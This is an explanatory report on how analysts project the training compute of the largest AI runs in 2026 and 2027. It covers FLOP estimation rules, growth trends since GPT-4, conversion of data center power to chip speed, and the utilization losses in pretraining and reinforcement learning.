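# Published projections of the largest AI training runs in 2026 and 2027

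## Training compute, its growth, and the slowdown after GPT-4

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers of the leading models now publish little about how they build them, but outsiders can often estimate training compute from a model's size and training data, or from the chips used to train it. The largest known language model of 2025 took more than a thousand times as much compute as the largest of 2020. Analysts base their projections mostly on the data centers that AI companies are building. They project roughly 10^27 to 10^28 operations for the largest training runs of 2026 and 2027, compared with about 2×10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

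### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster (a set of chips linked to work on one training run). Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. All later training is called post-training. Its most demanding part is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as programming jobs and the training program adjusts the parameters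 based on how the attempts score. Training compute usually covers both stages of the run that produces the final model, but not the experiments that preceded it.

For pretraining there is a simple rule: compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods of a nonprofit institute that keeps the main public database of AI models, explains where the six comes from. To process one token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. To learn from the token, the program must then work backward through the network and find how each parameter contributed to the error, which costs about twice as much again. Two plus four makes six. (Some models switch on only part of the network for each token. For those, only the active parameters count.)

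For a small model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 10^9 × 2×10^10 = 1.2×10^20 FLOP. A single H100 at peak speed would need 33 hours. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent utilization (the share of peak speed that does useful work), the job takes about three and a half days. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which is also the figure in Meta's paper, according to the dataset *Compute-intensive models*.

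OpenAI has not published either number for GPT-4, so researchers estimate its compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilization and the training time in seconds. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at about 3×10^14 FLOP/s, so at one-third utilization the total is about 2×10^25 FLOP, in line with the estimate in Epoch AI's database. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because Epoch also relied on secondhand reports of GPT-4's hardware and training time, and its guide uses the model as an example of a speculative estimate.

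When even the hardware used to train a model is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Almost every compute figure for a closed model has an error of about that size or larger, so small differences between models mean little.

### Five times a year

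Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, puts the cumulative rise among the five largest models at about 10,000-fold. Companies increased compute by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Because the chips improved, the cost of training has risen more slowly than the compute, at about 3.5 times a year.

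The often quoted growth rate of "four to five times a year" comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study of training compute. Compute for language models at first grew much faster, almost tenfold a year from 2017, because they started small. Around mid-2020 they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds, and growth slowed to about fivefold a year, though the interval for that later period was wide (3.1 to 7.3).

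As a check, the study extrapolated from GPT-3 (3×10^23 FLOP, May 2020). Growth of four times a year would have put the largest model at 1×10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023 and at 4×10^25 by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Growth of five times a year would have given 3×10^25 and 8×10^25. The institute's estimates for the two models, 2×10^25 and 5×10^25, fall between these figures. But the data behind the growth rates included both models. An analyst in 2020, with only the earlier data, could have chosen any rate from three to seven times a year and so forecast between about 7×10^24 and 7×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, a tenfold range after less than three years.

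The largest known training runs kept growing after GPT-4. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6×10^26 FLOP, 22 times GPT-4's total. That increase over 23 months works out to almost exactly fivefold a year. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5×10^26 FLOP, only slightly more, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in the second half of 2026. A company could have finished a larger run without disclosing the details.

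The Grok 4 figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warned that the estimate relies largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. That many H100-hours at 16-bit peak speed would yield 8.9×10^26 FLOP, so a total of 5×10^26 implies utilization of about 56 percent, above the 30 to 50 percent typical of large runs. Either xAI's engineers achieved unusually high utilization, or some of the arithmetic used fewer than 16 bits, or the estimate of H100-hours or total FLOP is somewhat off.

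### What slowed down

The slowdown was in state-of-the-art models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most of those released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by more than 50 over the same period.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
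|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.4×10^25 | 1.6 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 1×10^26 to 5×10^26 | 5 to 24 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 24 |

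Some of the low estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost entirely on Anthropic's remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and the range extends to 1.0×10^26 FLOP, almost five times GPT-4's training compute. The same list gives a speculative 1.5×10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, which would make that model an exception. Even these higher figures are far below 50 times GPT-4's compute.

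The models trained with the most compute were therefore no longer necessarily the best. Epoch AI gives Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large Meta model, as an example of heavy training without a clear lead on benchmarks. This is a slightly odd choice, because Epoch had earlier made a preliminary estimate that Behemoth used only two and a half times as much training compute as GPT-4. Grok 4 is a better example. Transformer notes that reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had tried a brute-force approach.

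The slowdown is clearest in OpenAI's models. Each whole-number generation of GPT had used around 100 times the compute of the one before, and GPT-4.5 was an intermediate step. *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025) quotes Chen placing it at the "next order of magnitude" after GPT-4, but he also mentioned efficiency improvements, so the tenfold increase may not be entirely in compute. *GPT 4.5* (Lockwood) quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said that the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the run over several clusters because no single one offered enough compute.

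In a breakdown of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 35 percent utilization, that is between 1.1×10^26 and 5.0×10^26 FLOP. The geometric mean of those two figures is about 11 times GPT-4's training compute. An older entry in Epoch's list of large models gives only 6.4×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, apparently inferred from benchmark scores. The hardware estimate deserves more weight, because inferring compute from benchmarks underestimates it for models that score poorly for their size, as GPT-4.5 did.

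Epoch AI is fairly confident that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It calls the exact figures uncertain and gives no number for GPT-5.

### Why OpenAI trained a smaller model

The Epoch AI article explains that until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1, then used reinforcement learning to learn to work through a problem at length before answering. With the new techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it required far less additional compute. In a run with 100 units of pretraining and 1 of post-training, tripling the pretraining raises the total from 101 to 301, while tripling the post-training raises it to 103.

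The researchers then give an example in dollars. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training, a model using reasoning techniques would reach about the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. They call the tenfold saving in pretraining rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark. The $200 million is also illustrative, and a footnote suggests that GPT-4.5 actually cost somewhat less than Grok 4's $500 million.

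OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run. Applying the same techniques to GPT-4.5 itself could have produced a still better model, but the argument is that this would have taken more time and more compute for experiments. In RL, the model has to generate every attempt that the training program scores, and a larger model generates more slowly and at greater cost. Developers also have to test their methods before they commit to a big run, and to design and collect good training tasks. OpenAI could have done all this at GPT-4.5's scale if it had waited.

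OpenAI had reasons to release GPT-5 soon. Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since as early as November 2023. In Epoch AI's account, OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this affected the decision, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, which means training a small model to imitate the large one.

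This does not mean that OpenAI was using less compute overall. The same article puts its spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. These figures are uncertain, come from press reports, and cover experiments as well as final runs. GPT-5 as a whole project probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, since the smaller figure for GPT-5 covers only its final run.

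According to Transformer, OpenAI also did not have enough chips to train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute, which would have needed about 800,000 H100s for months. Epoch AI data analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the type of chip used for AI training) at the start of 2025. Even a run of 10^27 FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4, would have tied up roughly half of them for three months, when customers and experiments also needed them. He called that "pretty irresponsible." He also pointed out that a hundredfold jump every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, while the same jump every three years requires it to grow about fivefold.

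At fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach 100 times GPT-4's compute in early 2026, so GPT-5 would have been ahead of the historical trend if it had reached that scale in August 2025. The trend doesn't explain why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. That was mainly because post-training improved performance with relatively little compute.

The two accounts agree, but they are not independent, because Josh You commented on a draft of the Epoch article and the Transformer piece's writer copy-edited it. Some support comes from Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer. He argued in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) that o1's advantage over GPT-4.5 on most problems showed pretraining was not the best use of compute at the time. xAI moved in the same direction even while it held the record. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement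 Learning* reported the company's statement that Grok 4 took ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3, though how to count such compute is contested.

A more pessimistic explanation is that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had intended GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5, but that the model never improved enough across the board to justify the name. Chen denied that returns were tailing off, telling Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 performed as OpenAI had projected from earlier models. Chen had a product to launch that day, so his statement is weak evidence by itself, but both accounts could easily be true. A model can improve exactly as predicted for ten times the compute and still disappoint if a much cheaper method has meanwhile produced larger gains on the tasks customers pay for. The difference matters for forecasts because companies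 would have little reason to use their new data centers for one enormous run if pretraining had run out of returns, but would go back to large runs if a cheaper method had only been better value for a while and its gains were then used up.

### The prediction for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. One estimate it cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute matches it in eight months, and tripling it from there doubles the total compute for the run. Epoch AI thought such growth could not last much more than a year. OpenAI was also adding chips quickly, so its next run would have more hardware.

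They had doubts about this themselves, because high-quality text for pretraining might run short, as might the environments in which models practice tasks during RL. They also doubted whether training compute was still well defined, since it was unclear whether a large model's compute should count toward a small model's total when the large model writes the small one's training data. They expected a return to the old growth rate, "though perhaps not for long." In comments to Transformer, You was more cautious about the scale and said he did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

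The prediction was correct on the narrow question. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs in its largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### What a projection tries to estimate

Data centers kept growing while the best models stayed small. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated in December 2025 that the largest site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month using 16-bit arithmetic, for a total of more than 4×10^26 FLOP. That site could have repeated the record run, Grok 4, in about five weeks. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, which comes to about 1.4×10^28 FLOP over three months.

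Numbers like these are capacity ceilings, meaning the largest run a cluster could perform if all of it were used for that run for a stated length of time. Projecting the largest training run in 2026 or 2027 usually involves starting from such a ceiling and estimating how much of it a company will use, which depends on how long the run lasts, how well the chips perform and what else the company needs them for. During the slowdown after GPT-4, the companies with the best models had good reasons to train well below what their chips allowed, so assuming full use could make a projection too high.

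Projections for a given year depend on whether a run is dated by when training finished or when the model was released. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 probably finished training in September 2024, five months before its public release. With compute growing fivefold a year, that gap changes the expected figure by about a factor of two.

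## From announced power to computing speed

Companies usually describe a planned data center by the electrical power it will draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). To turn that into a capacity ceiling, analysts first work out the site's peak speed from how much of the announced power is available so far, how much of it reaches the computing equipment, how many chips it can run and how fast those chips are. They then account for the length of the training run and the utilization.

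### One gigawatt of GB200 chips

Suppose a site can draw 1 GW at full load and contains only Nvidia's GB200, a chip from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. Some of the power goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and analysts call the rest IT power. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of total power to IT power at full load. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the institute's database of AI data centers, uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators, unless evidence about the site supports a different value. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the site has 833 MW of IT power.

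Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, put the chip's own power draw at 1,200 watts. Including its share of the server's ordinary processors, memory and networking brings the figure to 1,833 watts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Other computing equipment in the building adds about 14 percent, for a total of 2,090 watts per chip. Dividing 833 MW by 2,090 watts gives 399,000 chips.

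SemiAnalysis lists the GB200's peak speed with 16-bit numbers as 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s, so the rest is one multiplication:

400,000 chips × 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s = 10^21 FLOP/s

That is about 130 times the peak speed of the 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4.

The result depends on whether "1 GW" meant total power or IT power. If it meant total power, then with a peak PUE of 1.4 the site can run 342,000 chips at a combined 8.5×10^20 FLOP/s. If it meant IT power, the site can run 478,000 chips at a combined 1.2×10^21 FLOP/s, about 40 percent more. Across the 96 sites in its database, Epoch AI counts 19.6 GW of total power and 15.1 GW of IT power, a ratio of 1.3. Companies tend to publish lower PUEs (Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025), partly because these are averages over time, while a site needs enough power to cool its chips on the hottest days.

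OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good check on the arithmetic because its developer, Crusoe, disclosed both the number of chips and the power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 50,000 GB200s and 103 MW of IT power for each of the eight buildings, or 2,060 watts per chip, which is within 2 percent of the calculated figure. The whole campus has 400,000 chips, the same number as in the example, but Epoch AI's preferred estimate of total power is 147 MW per building, or almost 1.2 GW in all. Abilene relies on air-cooled chillers, which use more power than evaporative cooling. A ratio of 400,000 chips per gigawatt is therefore fair for an efficient operator but somewhat too high for Abilene.

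### Chip generation and precision

The table repeats the calculation for other Nvidia chips, again for 1 GW of total power and a peak PUE of 1.2. The row for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, instead uses Nvidia's own planning figure of 40,000 chips per 100 MW.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 1 GW | Peak 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | Peak 8-bit speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,450 W | 573,000 | 5.7×10^20 | 1.1×10^21 |
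| GB200 | 2,090 W | 399,000 | 1.0×10^21 | 2.0×10^21 |
| GB300 | 2,220 W | 376,000 | 9.4×10^20 | 1.9×10^21 |
| Rubin | not calculated | 400,000 | 1.6×10^21 | 7.0×10^21 |

A gigawatt can power 30 percent fewer GB200s than H100s, but each GB200 is enough faster that the site's total speed is about 75 percent higher. A gigawatt of the newer GB300s is slightly slower than a gigawatt of GB200s at 16-bit and 8-bit precision, because the GB300 draws more power and Nvidia quotes the same speeds for both chips. The GB300's improvements are in memory and 4-bit arithmetic.

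The Rubin row is probably optimistic, since Nvidia's figure assumes a large site built to Nvidia's own design. If the 100 MW covers only IT power, the row should be a sixth lower. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that another Texas site, using chips that have yet to arrive, will get 3.6 million H100-equivalents from 1,400 MW of IT power. That is 2.6 million per gigawatt, compared with the 3.5 million that Nvidia's figures imply. Even the lower number is about twice what Abilene gets from the same power, so a projection for late 2027 or 2028 that assumes today's chips could be only half the correct figure.

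Numerical precision matters about as much as the chip. On H100 and Blackwell chips, peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit arithmetic as with 16-bit, so the 1 GW example is a 10^21 FLOP/s site at 16-bit precision and a 2×10^21 FLOP/s site at 8-bit. Both figures are valid, but a projection that doesn't state its precision is ambiguous by a factor of two. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. The gain in practice is smaller than the doubling in peak speed. In tests that Patel and Nishball report, training a large Llama model on H100s was only about 1.6 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

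To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts each site's capacity to H100-equivalents. It adds up the peak 8-bit speed of all the chips at a site and divides by that of one H100, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. A GB200 has a peak speed of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s and so counts as 2.53 H100s, which means the 1 GW site in the example has about 1 million H100-equivalents. Using 16-bit speeds would give the same result, because both chips are half as fast at 16-bit.

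The H100's 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed, but Rubin's is 4.4 times its 16-bit speed. One Rubin chip therefore counts as 8.8 H100s at 8 bits and only 4 at 16 bits. Multiplying a Rubin cluster's H100-equivalents from Epoch AI's database by the H100's 16-bit speed overstates the cluster's 16-bit speed by a factor of 2.2. This shortcut is harmless for the clusters of 2025 and most of those of 2026, but it could distort projections for 2027.

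Power can be a poor guide to computing speed when a data center doesn't use Nvidia chips. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had more IT power than any other site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), but it ranks third by computing capacity in Epoch AI's database. Amazon uses its own Trainium2 chips there, which deliver about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with roughly 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200.

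### Reading an announcement

The power capacity announced for a campus is usually what it will have when complete, which may be years away. Stargate, the building program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, is an extreme case. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted over 9 GW of planned capacity at seven US sites in April 2026, of which 0.3 GW was operating. Plans also change. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but dropped the plan, and Microsoft took on the adjacent site. An analyst who had already credited OpenAI with the extra capacity would have had to reassign it to a competitor.

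Companies also sometimes report total power and sometimes IT power. Among the Stargate sites, the developer Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power for its Shackelford County campus, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of total power. Epoch AI uses both measures, listing Abilene at 1.2 GW of total power in its Stargate article and 824 MW of IT power in its ranking. When OpenAI disclosed its company-wide capacity in gigawatts without saying which measure it used, Epoch AI put a 90 percent chance on IT power, partly because a total power figure would have implied surprisingly few chips.

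Chip counts can be ambiguous too, because "GPU" has had several meanings. A Blackwell GPU is a package containing two dies, the separate pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Nvidia joins two of these packages to a CPU to make a GB200 superchip. The 400,000 chips in the example are packages, so the same site could also be described as having 800,000 dies or 200,000 superchips. In Epoch AI's experience, an industry source who mentions 50,000 GB200s usually means 50,000 packages. Reported power can help check which unit is meant. If Abilene's figure of 50,000 per building counted superchips, each building would need about 209 MW of IT power, twice what Crusoe reported.

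In March 2025, *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reported that Nvidia would count each die as a GPU from Rubin onward, so a rack of 72 packages would be called the "NVL144." Nvidia now sells the Rubin rack as the NVL72, with 72 GPUs. Forecasts written in between may count dies instead of packages.

An analyst who has the right number of chips can still use the wrong speed. Nvidia's headline speeds for the H100 and Blackwell assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the numbers in a calculation. Patel and colleagues say that no one uses it. Nvidia lists 3.6×10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits for a rack of 72 GB200s, or 5×10^15 per chip, which is double the usable speed. The H100's 16-bit speed with sparsity and its 8-bit speed without it are easy to confuse, because both are 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia gives Rubin's training speeds without sparsity, so halving them would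 make an estimate too low.

Knowing a chip's generation isn't enough to determine its speed. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* gives 16-bit speeds of 1,750, 2,250 and 2,500 trillion FLOP/s for different versions of the Blackwell chip, depending mainly on how much power each can draw. Many announcements also count chips from different generations in a single total. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs equals 100,000 H100-equivalents if they are all H100s, 253,000 if they are all GB200s, and about 176,000 if they are half and half. Google's sites are especially mixed. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Nebraska campus runs four kinds of Google's own TPU chips, and projects that its computing capacity will rise 4.5-fold by late 2028 while its IT power rises by only two thirds.

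A building can also look finished before its chips are running. Building permits for Abilene's third and fourth buildings set completion for March 2026. Satellite images showed both looking complete late that month, and Epoch AI counted them as operational. On April 22 Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was running at Abilene, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI halved its estimate the next day and now dates the other two to late May. That may still be too early. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that they were not yet online in June.

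Installed chips may not be ready for a large training run at first, particularly when the design is new. In August 2025, two months after the first GB200 racks reached Abilene, Patel and Nishball wrote that no one had completed a large training run on such racks. The software was immature, and the copper connections inside the racks kept failing. Patel and Nishball expected considerable improvement by the end of that year. Still, a projection in which a record run starts on the day a site opens leaves no time to fix such problems.

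### How Epoch AI estimates a site

Most of the site figures in public projections come from Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to model data centers, but outsiders can't easily check its model because SemiAnalysis sells it to companies, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains.

Epoch AI's researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. From above, an AI data center can resemble a warehouse, so they look for rows of cooling fans, backup diesel generators and an electrical substation. Images taken over time show when builders cleared the land, finished the roof and installed the cooling equipment.

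Permits add information that images can't provide. Backup generators pollute the air, so operators normally need an air quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and their capacity. It may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Operators used to install enough backup power for the whole site, so generator capacity indicated the site's size, but this is less and less true of the largest sites. Company statements are another source, and they sometimes give the number of chips.

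When there is no chip count, Epoch AI often estimates IT power from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling capacity has to be large enough for the IT power. Using the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling units, Epoch AI modeled how capacity depends on the number of fans, their diameter and the size of the unit. One building at Google's Omaha campus has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, for which the model gives 210.5 MW of cooling. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to almost the same number.

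The method can also produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW for a single building, which they recognized as unrealistic. Based on manufacturers' specifications, Epoch AI says the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the model's estimate. The estimates were closer in Epoch AI's comparisons, at 77 to 118 percent of a reference value, but the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data, which makes theComparisons a weaker test than they appear. Overall, the researchers expect 80 percent of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

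To convert IT power to computing speed, the researchers also need to know which chips a site uses. If the company hasn't named the chips, they assume the site contains whatever its owner was buying about three months before it opened. This works well for a company that buys one kind of chip at a time, but less well during a change of generation, when a wrong guess between H100s and GB200s changes the estimate by about 75 percent.

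The cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. Contracts between AI companies and data center owners are often secret, so it can be unclear who uses a site and how much of it they use. Epoch AI treats buildings within about 10 kilometers of each other as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. A site's total speed may therefore be more than any single training run could use.

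For sites that have held or are expected to hold the record for computing capacity, Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80 percent of the time, and its opening dates to be within three months. For other sites, which it has researched less, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months. These margins are the researchers' own judgments of their accuracy. For a record-holding site estimated at 1 million H100-equivalents, the 80 percent range is about 770,000 to 1.3 million.

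The error in the date can matter just as much when a projection is for a specific calendar year. A record site that Epoch AI dates to October 2026 could have opened in July, early enough for a three-month run to finish that year, or in January 2027. Estimates for sites still under construction are less certain than either range suggests, and Epoch AI thinks these sites are more likely to open late than early.

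## From computing speed to a finished run

To get from a site's peak speed to the size of a training run, analysts multiply four numbers:

C = F × s × u × T

C is the training compute in FLOP, F is the peak speed of all the site's chips in FLOP/s, s is the share of those chips that work on the run, u is the utilization, and T is the length of the run in seconds. The 1 GW site of GB200s has a peak speed of 10^21 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If all its chips work on one run for 10^7 seconds (116 days) at 30 to 40 percent utilization, the result is:

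10^21 × 1 × (0.3 to 0.4) × 10^7 = 3×10^27 to 4×10^27 FLOP

That is six to eight times the estimate for Grok 4 and roughly 140 to 190 times GPT-4's total. It is an upper limit, because companies rarely use all their chips for a single run.

The utilization and F must be for the same numerical precision. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles F but sped up the work only about 1.6-fold in Patel and Nishball's tests, so a run that reaches 40 percent of the 16-bit peak would reach about 32 percent of the 8-bit peak. On that basis, the 1 GW site could produce 4.8×10^27 to 6.4×10^27 FLOP with 8-bit numbers. Doubling F but keeping utilization at 40 percent would give 8×10^27 FLOP, which is probably too high.

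### Why chips reach only part of their peak speed

Engineers usually measure utilization as model FLOP utilization, or MFU. They multiply the number of tokens a run processes per second by the operations each token requires (about six per active parameter) and divide by the chips' peak speed. Extra work, such as recalculating results to save memory, doesn't count.

Much of the loss comes from communication. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide it among chips that exchange results many times in each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of training methods, puts the loss from exchanging parameters and gradients (the calculated corrections to the parameters) at 10 to 15 percent with only 64 GPUs. Dividing the model's layers among four groups of chips causes a loss of 15 to 25 percent, because some groups wait for others at the start and end of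 each step.

All the chips also have to finish each step together, so one chip that runs 10 percent slow delays the rest by 10 percent. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes a ByteDance run whose utilization fell from 40 to 30 percent as more chips slowed slightly. Utilization recovered after engineers removed the slow chips and restarted the run.

Failures also lengthen a run. Goodput is the share of a run's duration spent on useful progress rather than on crashes, restarts and repeated work. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports goodput of 97 percent for Gemini 1.0 and 93 percent for the larger Gemini 2.5 run.

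Few developers publish both MFU and goodput for the same run. The AI company Reflection did so in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It pretrained Beam on 6,144 GB300 chips for 21.9 days. The run restarted 103 times, and goodput was 77 percent. MFU was 21 percent when the run was going smoothly but averaged 18 percent, because the chips typically needed half an hour after each restart to get back to 90 percent of their normal speed.

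Since T in the formula is calendar time, u should include both kinds of loss. For Beam, u is 0.18 × 0.77, or about 14 percent. With a peak speed of 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the formula gives 3.7×10^24 FLOP. The rule for pretraining, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP for Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, so the two methods agree to within about 10 percent.

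Beam's 14 percent utilization is probably a low case. Across the models in Epoch AI's database, utilization has ranged from 17 to 55 percent. Beam uses less than 5 percent of its parameters for each token, so the chips do little arithmetic relative to the data they move. It was also Reflection's first open-weight model, and goodput rose to 92 percent for the last 3.4 days after a round of fixes. At 14 percent utilization, the 1 GW site would produce only 1.4×10^27 FLOP in 116 days.

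The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* cites an even lower figure, from an internal memo that put xAI's MFU at about 11 percent when the company had around 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low, but also said that most of xAI's competitors had difficulty getting past 40 percent. The 11 percent seems to describe xAI's whole fleet, including chips that stood idle while researchers studied results and decided what to try next. If so, it mixes s with u and would be too low for a single large run.

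Failures are a bigger problem in larger runs. Beam's run on 6,144 chips had to restart about every five hours, and resuming training took a median of 9.7 minutes. With the same failure rate per chip, a run on 400,000 chips would fail every four to five minutes, and it would make hardly any progress if each failure stopped the whole run.

A record run therefore needs software that lets the healthy chips keep working. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains that Google's system drops the affected group of chips and resumes within tens of seconds, instead of waiting ten minutes or more for replacements. Google researchers simulated this approach on larger clusters in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), assuming each chip fails once a year on average. Goodput was 88 percent with 150,000 chips, 69 percent with 600,000 and 58 percent with 1.2 million.

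The simulation's assumed failure rate may be too high, since Beam's restarts average about one per chip every three years. At that rate, 400,000 chips would fail about as often as 120,000 do in the simulation, and goodput would be around 90 percent. So 30 to 40 percent utilization seems reasonable for an experienced developer with good recovery software, although the upper end is optimistic for a first run on that many chips.

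### Why reinforcement learning gets less from the same chips

In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In RL the model first has to write its attempts one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to fetch parameters from memory. Fetching them takes longer than the arithmetic. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, this leaves most of a GPU's computing capacity idle when a large model of Beam's type generates text.

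The attempts also vary greatly in length. In the workloads *RollPacker* (2025) examines, three quarters of the attempts were no longer than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest ran to 16,000. If the training program waits for the whole batch, chips that finish short attempts sit idle until the longest one is done. Generating the attempts took about 70 percent of the time in each training step.

*TAILROLL* (2026) reports a similar share, 50 to 76 percent, with the chips idle for 17 to 57 percent of that phase. In *TIDE* (2026), idle and inefficient chips waste 17 to 40 percent of the GPU-hours in each step. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes a case in which the GPUs spent half of their total time waiting for the slowest worker. All four papers propose remedies for this problem, so their authors had some reason to pick workloads where it is severe.

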